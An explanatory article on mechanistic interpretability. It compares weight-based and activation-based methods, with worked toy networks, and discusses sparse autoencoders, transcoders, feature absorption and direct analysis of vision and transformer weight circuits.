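# Interpreting neural networks through their weights, and why activations have received more attention

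## What is the difference between a network's weights and its activations?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps, which involve two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that the network learns in training. They stay fixed once training ends, so the network uses the same weights for every input. The activations are the numbers that it computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. For example, a chatbot's weights are stored in a file that its developer can copy to another machine, whereas its activations exist only while it processes a user's text.

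Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks do what they do. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines one branch, mechanistic interpretability, as reverse engineering a network's learned weights into algorithms that people can follow. The best-known methods work on activations, even though this definition suggests that weights would be the main object of study. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares this approach to studying a program through its runtime variables without ever looking at the source code.

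### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons and one output, y. Each neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that training has produced these six weights:

h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ − 1·x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−1·x₁ + 1·x₂)

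y = 1·h₁ + 1·h₂

Most real networks also add a learned constant, called a bias, to each sum, but here the biases are zero. We can run the network twice, on the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 4).

| | Input (3, 1) | Input (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into neuron 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Weights into neuron 2 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Weights into the output | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Activation h₁ | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(−3) = 0 |
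| Activation h₂ | ReLU(−2) = 0 | ReLU(3) = 3 |
| Output y | 2 | 3 |

The weights are the same in both columns, and the activations all differ. With these weights, neuron 1 outputs x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and zero otherwise, and neuron 2 does the same with the inputs swapped. So y is the distance between the two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|, for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. Together with the architecture (the fixed plan that specifies which numbers multiply which), the weights determine the network's behaviour on all possible inputs, which no finite table of activations does.

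A researcher who recorded only activations could easily misunderstand this network. If every test input had x₁ larger than x₂, neuron 2 would look dead, and the formula y = x₁ − x₂ would fit every observation but be wrong for half of all possible inputs. *Weight Oracles* (2026), a paper on reading weights with language models, raises the same concern about real models, where activation-based methods cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless somebody knows which inputs to probe.

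Six weights are easy to reason about, but large models have hundreds of billions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah argued that the weights are still the right place to look for a complete account of a network. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by trying every input, whereas the weights are a finite description of it. Olah likens the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. This seems better than Goodfire's comparison to source code, because weights, like a compiled program, lack the variable names and comments that come with source code.

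The same comparison shows why weights are hard to study in isolation. A reader learns little from an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Likewise, a weight only describes how one activation affects another, and Olah concludes that understanding a weight requires understanding the activations at both ends. The weight −1 on x₂ in the small network, for example, could be part of a thermostat or a currency trade.

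### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the description of transformers that most interpretability researchers now use.

A transformer begins with an embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any point is the sum of the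 original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers can therefore multiply one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix to get "virtual weights", which describe the earlier layer's direct linear effect on the later one.

The layers between the embedding and the unembedding are of two alternating types. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. Each head has four weight matrices. It uses the query and key matrices to compute an attention pattern, which specifies how much each position takes from each earlier position. The value and output matrices determine what the head takes from those earlier positions and what it adds to the stream at the destination. The heads in a layer work independently, and the layer adds their outputs together.

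MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix, applies ReLU or a smoother function such as GeLU to each resulting number, multiplies by an output matrix and adds the result back to the stream. It is a much larger version of the hand-worked network above. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the layer's neurons, and there are typically four neurons for each dimension of the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. They have also been the harder part to understand, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis because they had made so little progress in understanding them.

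| Part | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of the model | Embedding and unembedding matrices | Residual stream, scores for the next token |
| Attention head | Query, key, value and output matrices | Attention pattern; query, key and value vectors |
| MLP layer | Input and output matrices | Neuron values |

Many papers confusingly call the attention pattern "attention weights", but it is one of the activations because the model computes it afresh for every text.

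Neurons also differ from dimensions of the residual stream. The function inside an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons natural things to examine. Nothing singles out the stream's individual dimensions in this way. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would change the numbers in those matrices but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same, so a single number in one of these matrices need not mean anything by itself.

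### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

If the dimensions of the stream are arbitrary, researchers need another unit of analysis, and they usually use the feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a noun. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. In this model, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

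*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) does not commit to a single definition of a feature. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words would rule out features that humans do not understand. Some researchers count any function of the input as a feature, but Olah objects that an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car".

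Some neurons stand for a single feature, but researchers have found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the evidence for such neurons to a 2013 study of vision models by Szegedy and co-workers, who found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020 Geva and co-workers found that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

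The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and we measure each feature by how far the activation vector points along its direction. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the measurements are 1, −½ and −½. The two nonzero readings for absent features are interference. ReLU sets both to zero, so the network can represent any one of the three features in two dimensions without error. But when features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each measures ½, half its true strength. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and two rarely occur together.

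Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur, but wrote that they did not know how far the results carry over to real networks.

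Polysemantic neurons and superposition can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. The residual stream has no neurons, but it can hold more features than it has dimensions. Conversely, two neurons could store two features along the diagonals between them. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the feature directions are orthogonal and there are no more features than neurons. Researchers also disagree about how much trouble neurons cause for interpretation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features that sparse autoencoders find.

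### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for finding features that lie in superposition. It is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If z is the activation vector, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(Ez + b)

ẑ = Df + c

The encoder, with matrix E and bias b, turns z into the sparse code f. This code has many more entries than z, but most of them should be zero. The decoder, with matrix D and bias c, then rebuilds an approximation ẑ of the original vector. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of f says how much of that direction to use. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small over a great many activation vectors:

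loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖f‖₁

The term ‖z − ẑ‖² is the reconstruction error. The term ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the entries of f, and it penalises the SAE for using many directions at once. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. Shu and colleagues note that a higher α gives sparser codes but poorer reconstructions.

The weights of the model under study do not appear in these equations. Researchers need them to run the model and collect z, but the SAE receives only z. It can supply a dictionary of what the activations represent, but it does not show how the model computed them.

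A transcoder gets part of the way towards that second question. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes in the vector x that enters an MLP layer and learns to imitate what the layer puts out:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where T(x) is the transcoder's output and λ plays the role of α. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared the two tools on a language model with 410 million weights. They looked at 50 random features from each without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable against 38 of the SAE's. On this small sample, at least, imitating the layer did not make the features any harder to interpret.

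The advantage of transcoders shows up when one asks how features in different layers connect. With SAEs, the effect of an early feature on a later one has to pass through the MLP layer, where it depends on everything else in the input. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the direct effect of feature i on a later feature j at the same token is a simple product:

(activation of i) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

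Here dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the residual stream, and eⱼ is the direction that feature j is sensitive to. The activation changes with the input, but dᵢ · eⱼ stays the same, and we can calculate it from the weights without running the model.

The same sort of calculation can link a feature to the model's vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder direction by the embedding matrix of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to see which tokens would directly activate it. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

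### Ablation

Researchers test such accounts by ablation, which means removing or shrinking part of a network and checking whether its output changes. In the hand-worked network, setting neuron 2 to zero makes no difference on the input (3, 1), because that neuron is already at zero. On the input (1, 4), it reduces the output from 3 to 0. An ablation result therefore applies only to the inputs tested, even when it seems to show that a part does nothing.

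Researchers can ablate weights as well as activations. In this example, removing the weights into neuron 2 would have the same effect as ablating the activation. In larger networks the two kinds of ablation give different information, since one weight matrix may contribute to many computations and a researcher may want to remove only a piece of it. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original, relies on ablating such pieces.

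### What counts as weight-focused work

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes activation-based research, which studies how a model responds to inputs, from weight-based research, which inspects the weights directly. Few methods are purely weight-based.

Their own method comes close to using weights alone. They study CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space, and split the combined value and output matrices of each attention head into pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes. Then they look for short phrases whose position in the shared space matches each direction. For one head, the strongest direction matched "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". The method needs no images or further training, and they call it data-free. But someone still has to write the list of phrases and run CLIP's text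 half on it, so naming the directions uses activations.

A stricter case is *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), where a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network. The paper compares this task to reading a program rather than watching a computation.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, but it needs data to do so. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Their method tries to split the weights so that only a few parts matter on any given input, which requires running the model on a lot of text. The need for data may be unavoidable. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and that the weights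 alone do not show which split matches what the model does in practice. They used activations to choose a split, and trained each of their decompositions on two billion tokens.

Other researchers start from features learned from activations and use weights to interpret them. The transcoder calculation above does this, as does WeightLens, a method that Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Insights* (2025). For each transcoder feature, WeightLens looks for tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to it, and lists the tokens that should activate the feature. It then runs the model on these tokens and discards those that don't activate the feature, because a strong connection in the weights does not always have the expected effect when the model runs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that much of a transformer's behaviour depends on context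 and cannot be read from the weights alone.

Researchers reasonably disagree about whether transcoders are a weight-based or an activation-based method. Dunefsky and colleagues call their circuit analysis with transcoders weights-based. Braun and colleagues class transcoders as activation-based, because a transcoder is a simpler function fitted to the activations and does not have the form of the original network. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is mathematically a special case of parameter decomposition, and so count it as a weight-based method.

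How we define weight-based methods matters a good deal when comparing the sizes of the two fields. Counting only methods that never run the model would leave out parameter decomposition, probably the most ambitious attempt to explain weights, while counting every method that involves a calculation on weights would include transcoder research, much of which grew out of work on SAEs. A workable compromise is to count methods meant to explain the model's own weights, regardless of what data they need.

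## What can activations fail to show about a network's computation?

Researchers train an SAE on the activations at one point in a network, and the training does not depend on how later layers use those activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is a serious problem for any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation.

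The post distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations are the directions that best describe the statistics of the activations, for instance by encoding them in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the quantities that the model's computations use. One way to look for these would be to graph the whole network, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature affects another, and choose the features that make the graph simplest. The two sets of features could be the same, but the post gives four thought experiments in which they would differ. Other people have measured something similar to each one, though their measurements usually support only part of the example.

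### Structure that the network does not use

Suppose a network takes in two numbers, x and y, and every data point lies on a complicated curve. The network has not learned about the curve and treats x and y as unrelated. Someone who studies the activations will still find the curve, because activations are transformed inputs, and may well conclude that it matters to the network. Real text contains many statistical patterns, and no finite network can use all of them.

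The clearest measurement comes from GPT-2 small. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, examined the direction along which the activations at one site varied most. After the first position in a text, this direction had no functional effect. A standard SAE nevertheless spent 593 dictionary entries on it, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output spent two. (Papers call these entries latents, which helps to keep them apart from the features that the network itself uses.)

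Finding a clear pattern in a network's activations does not settle whether the network uses it. GPT-2 small represents the days of the week as a circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 prompts about days correctly, and Shi and colleagues note that no one had tested whether the circle affects the model's output. In Mistral 7B, a larger model that also has the circle, replacing only the circular part of a layer's activations had most of the effect of replacing all of them.

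SAEs may even find interpretable latents in a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for both kinds of network, where a score measures how well a written description of a latent predicts when it activates. The scores may be partly at fault, because Shi and colleagues report a large gap between trained and random networks that play chess, where researchers can check latents against board positions.

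Evidence also suggests that a small part of an activation vector can have most of the influence. In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and co-workers isolated the part of a concept's vector that affects which words the network is likely to produce. This part accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. When they replaced it with the same part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. An SAE that minimises reconstruction error would concentrate on the remainder. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

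### A dictionary that differs from the network's own

In the second example, the activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE might use 500 latents, each covering a tiny segment of the curve. The network's later layers might instead use 100 directions that divide most of the curve more coarsely but a few crucial segments more finely. Both dictionaries are sparse, so the activations alone do not show which one the network uses.

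Researchers have confirmed the half of this claim that concerns SAEs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs trained on points from a circle, which two coordinates describe completely. The SAEs could still reduce their loss slightly by tiling the circle with more latents. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and co-workers found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Across five SAE designs, reconstructions of curved features kept improving long after the latents outnumbered the dimensions that the curve occupies. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the final digit and others for the decade. These results don't show that the network itself divides the curve differently, which is the more important half of the claim.

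The dictionary also depends on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type relies on an assumption about how concepts are laid out. A ReLU SAE works best if a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents, needs concepts that differ in angle and occupy equal numbers of dimensions. When these assumptions fail, the SAE misses concepts, and different types miss different ones.

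A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) generated artificial activations from known features. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of those features. On real activations, SAEs with partly random directions or activation patterns scored almost as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability). Shi and colleagues add that the other parts of these SAEs were still trained, and that random directions did markedly worse in a different test, which used latents to control a known circuit.

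### Red squares and blue circles

The third example has four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers of the network read colour and shape as two separate variables. To work out what an SAE with four latents would learn, we give each colour and each shape its own direction, all at right angles to each other, so that a red square is the sum of "red" and "square".

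| Latents | Active for a red square | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 2, each at strength 1 | 2 |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 1, at strength √2 | about 1.41 |

The penalties assume that each dictionary direction has length 1. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every object exactly, so training favours the combined one no matter how small the penalty's weight is, even though the network computes with colour and shape.

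In larger spaces, SAEs can favor separate features over combinations, as one of the post's authors explained in the comments. If three features from each of two sets are active at once, a dictionary of pairs needs nine active latents, while a dictionary of separate features needs only six. But the network could be using the pairs even then, because a network does not necessarily use the sparsest representation.

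The evidence for this example is mixed. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* was a direct test, but its author later conceded that the first dataset was badly constructed and that the SAE was not really learning combinations of its true features. Leask and co-workers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2. With about four of its 2,304 latents active at a time, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions. In similar work by Bussmann and co-workers, a latent for "Einstein" split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Many latents therefore look like combinations, but Shi and colleagues point out that this test involves neither activations nor interventions, so it cannot show whether the network uses the combinations or their parts.

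One commenter on the Apollo post thought the distinction hardly mattered, because adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of "red". The commenter also thought it would be valuable to know which human concepts a network represents, even if we had divided them up wrongly. The author replied that the same defence would justify studying raw neurons, which also contain all the right information divided up wrongly. The commenter's point seems fair for monitoring a model for certain concepts, but not for reverse engineering it.

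### One useful direction out of ten

The fourth example is a layer that approximates x². A smaller version has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), and the output y = h₁ + 2h₂. This equals x² when x is 0, 1 or 2, and is close to it in between. If we add 2 to h₁ and subtract 1 from h₂, the output stays the same. The output depends only on the activations' component along the direction (1, 2), which we can read off the output weights.

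Suppose we had only the activations for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, would give roughly (2, 1) as the main direction. The main direction would change with the inputs, but the weights would still give (1, 2).

The post's version has ten neurons, so nine of the ten independent directions have no effect on the output. Readers who tried PCA reported two dominant directions. One reader recovered the right direction by applying PCA to gradients, which measure how the output responds to each activation. But gradients depend on the later weights, so this result, if anything, supports the post's argument.

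In such a small network, one could look at the output weights directly, so the post imagines a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions in superposition, each spread over ten neurons. Each function has its own ten-dimensional space, these spaces overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters. An SAE would find many directions that are active on the right sort of input and look fairly interpretable, but the next layer would use few of them. Nobody has shown that real models are like this, and one commenter doubted that such artefacts were common, given how SAE results look.

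### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Two well-documented faults of SAEs seem to come from the same problem. One is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several narrow latents in place of one general latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of "math" splitting into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. The paper also reports that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, had one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l.

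Splits like this can be harmless, and even useful, but training can favour splitting when there is no finer structure to find. In work described by Shi and colleagues, Makelov and co-workers generated data from two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. Splitting is a common enough worry that researchers have also tested parameter decomposition for it.

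Feature absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general latent stays inactive on some of the inputs it seems to stand for because a more specific latent represents the general feature there. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". Ablating this latent lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect vanished when they removed the "starts with S" component. So the network did use the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE's general latent failed to show it.

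This happens because the sparsity penalty favors activating fewer latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can fold "starts with S" into the "short" latent and activate one latent instead of two without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. The features were at right angles to each other, so absorption can occur without superposition.

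The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The average absorption rate reached about 35% in some SAEs and was higher in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues caution that these figures cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand. The measurements also rely on comparing latents with a classifier trained to detect first letters, which may not match the network's own features.

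Newer work treats feature splitting and absorption as consequences of the training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which a general feature and its special cases are almost never a stable solution, but become stable once absorption makes them mutually exclusive. Jin, Wang and colleagues, in *C²R*, still call splitting pervasive and absorption widespread in large dictionaries. They attribute both to training that treats each input separately, and propose a penalty for inconsistency across inputs.

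### Adding information about the computation

If the problem is that SAEs lack information about the network, end-to-end SAEs supply some through the training objective. Braun and colleagues put the SAE's reconstruction back into GPT-2 small and trained the SAE to preserve the network's predictions rather than the activations themselves. In another version, they also trained it to preserve the activations of later layers.

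| What the SAE preserves | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in the network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE therefore needed at least about twice as many active latents for similar performance. But an SAE trained only to preserve the network's predictions reproduced the later layers' activations poorly, so the network may have been computing the same predictions in a different way. Including later activations in the objective mostly fixed this. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training.

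Transcoders model a layer's computation directly, but they can get it wrong. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. They normally found the right solution, which uses two features per input, one for positive values and one for negative values. He then repeated a single data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a feature for that point alone, because training favours fewer active features and this one replaced three. It had memorised the point, even though the network doesn't treat that point differently from any other.

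Olah removed this feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which records how each output changes with each input. He presents the results as preliminary. He also argues that the stakes are higher for transcoders than for SAEs, because an awkward description of activations is only hard to use, but a wrong account of a computation can mislead people about what the network will do on new inputs.

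A further problem with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, is that they can skip steps in a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output but had no active features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table directly from the inputs to the answer, because letting an active feature write to one more layer adds almost nothing to the penalty.

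The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders did not have this imbalance. A commenter objected that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which the toy experiment had not tested.

The Apollo authors regard transcoders, end-to-end SAEs and crosscoders (SAEs trained on several layers at once) as steps in the right direction, but doubt that the basic version of any public method handles all four examples. A commenter used the first example to explain why. If a layer merely rotates a curve, a transcoder can cut the curve into segments and map each segment to its rotated copy, even though the network does not use the curve. The authors agreed, and also accepted that theirs was "not a knockdown argument"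 against starting with activations. Several commenters still thought activations were a good place to start. Researchers can alter a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. This helps to rule out features that the network does not use, but it does not show that the network computes in terms of the remaining ones.

### Do weights fare any better?

The post suggests decomposing weights as another approach, since they contain the network's entire functional structure. One commenter objected that we can't judge a network's safety from its weights until we know what the inputs mean. Someone could understand every weight in a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it was safe, because the same weights might be safe for one choice of A and B and dangerous for another.

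This is a good argument against studying weights without any data, but it does not justify studying activations alone. Learning what A and B are would not reveal how the classifier tells them apart. The commenter's broader doubt applies equally to both approaches: researchers can use interpretability to see what a network computes, but it is much harder to discover that the network lacks a concept or value it ought to have.

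## What has been learned by reading weight matrices directly?

The simplest way to study weights is to take an ordinary trained network and inspect its weight matrices, or multiply several of them together. A weight is hard to interpret unless we know what the activations at both ends represent, so researchers have mostly studied weights for which they could determine this. In vision models, they first worked out what individual neurons respond to and then read the weights connecting them. In language models, they multiplied weight matrices together to express the result in terms of vocabulary tokens, whose meanings people already know.

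### Circuits in a vision model

In 2020 and 2021, Olah and others at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of articles about Google's image classifier InceptionV1. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of numbers, often 5 by 5, which researchers can view as a small picture.

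In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used these grids to explain how the network detects curves. The network has a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. These neurons take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. In the grid that connects a simple detector to a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. So the later neuron is most active when there is a matching piece of curve at every point along the arc. The weights from simple detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the arc, and the whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the later neuron.

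The same approach worked for a more abstract circuit that spans four layers. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. The grids also encode position. For example, a neuron for a head with a neck has positive weights for the head only on the correct side. Olah reported in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right.

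It is easy to invent a plausible story about a set of weights, so the group also tested its account by rebuilding part of the network. They wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these detectors with the ones the network had learned, using synthetic curves, and found that they responded in roughly the same way across a range of radii and orientations. This is unusually strong evidence for interpretability research, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced neurons that do not detect curves. The account may still be incomplete, since the learned detectors have many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

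All this depended on a great deal of earlier work with activations. To find out what a neuron responds to, the group collected images that activate it and generated artificial images that activate it as strongly as possible. Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

Even when the neurons are clear, the number of weights is a problem. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, usually looked at only the largest weights and did not know how much of the explanation lay in the many small ones. Neurons also influence each other across several layers. To handle this, *Visualizing Weights* multiplies the matrices in between, ignoring the nonlinear functions, to get what it calls expanded weights. For example, one neuron takes its strongest inputs from several neurons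 that distinguish black and white from colour, and the expanded weights showed that together these inputs check for the absence of colour in the centre.

Expanded weights can also hide a connection completely. InceptionV1's boundary detectors respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture excites some of their inputs and inhibits others, depending on which side it is on, and these effects cancel in the expanded weights. The same cancellation occurs in the hand-worked network that computes |x₁ − x₂|. Its expanded weight from x₁ to the output is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, and the one from x₂ is also 0, although the output depends on both.

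Polysemantic neurons were a more serious obstacle. Olah and colleagues point out that when two neurons with five meanings each are connected, that single connection stands for 25 possible relationships. They also found that the network sometimes moves a feature from a dedicated neuron into polysemantic ones. For example, one neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps in the known family and were not apparent from individual neurons.

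### Query-key and output-value circuits

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues found a way to read a transformer's weights without first interpreting its neurons. They studied small models with attention layers but no MLP layers. If we ignore biases and a normalisation step, as they did, the only nonlinear part of such a model is computing the attention patterns. Everything else is matrix multiplication, so we can multiply the weight matrices together to get matrices whose rows and columns both correspond to tokens.

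The simplest case is a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix, the product W_U W_E gives the score of every next token for every current token. Such a model can at best learn how often one token follows another. The same product appears in every transformer, as the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding. In larger models, it often helps predict pairs that don't follow from general rules of grammar, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

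An attention head's pattern depends on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, and what the head adds to the stream depends on the value and output matrices only through the product W_O W_V. If a position takes a fraction A of its attention from an earlier position with stream vector x, the head adds A · W_O W_V x. In a one-layer model, x is just the embedding of a token (leaving aside information about its position), so each head has two complete tables:

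query-key (QK) circuit: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

output-value (OV) circuit: W_U W_O W_V W_E

The QK and OV circuits are both tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A QK entry shows how strongly one token attends to another, and an OV entry shows how attending to a token changes the score of a possible next token.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "red", "blue" and "the", and the stream has two dimensions. The embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the unembedding uses the same three vectors. The head has a single internal dimension, with W_V = (1, −1) and W_O = (2, −2). When the head attends to "red", the value is 1·1 − 1·0 = 1, so it adds (2, −2) to the stream. This raises the score of "red" by 2, lowers that of "blue" by 2, and leaves that of "the" unchanged, since 2 − 2 = 0. Repeating the calculation for "blue" and "the" gives the whole OV circuit.

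| Token attended to | Value | Change to "red" | Change to "blue" | Change to "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| "blue" | −1 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the head puts 75% of its attention on "red" and 25% on "blue", the score of "red" rises by 0.75·2 − 0.25·2 = 1. The table shows that this head copies the colours it attends to, whatever the text, and we can see this without running the model. The table does not show how often the head attends to colours, which depends on the QK circuit and the text.

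Elhage and colleagues looked for large entries in the tables of real one-layer models and found that most heads used an enormous share of their capacity for copying. Some heads could copy a word even when it was split into tokens differently. A name such as "Ralph" is often one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. These heads attended from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raised the score of "alph".

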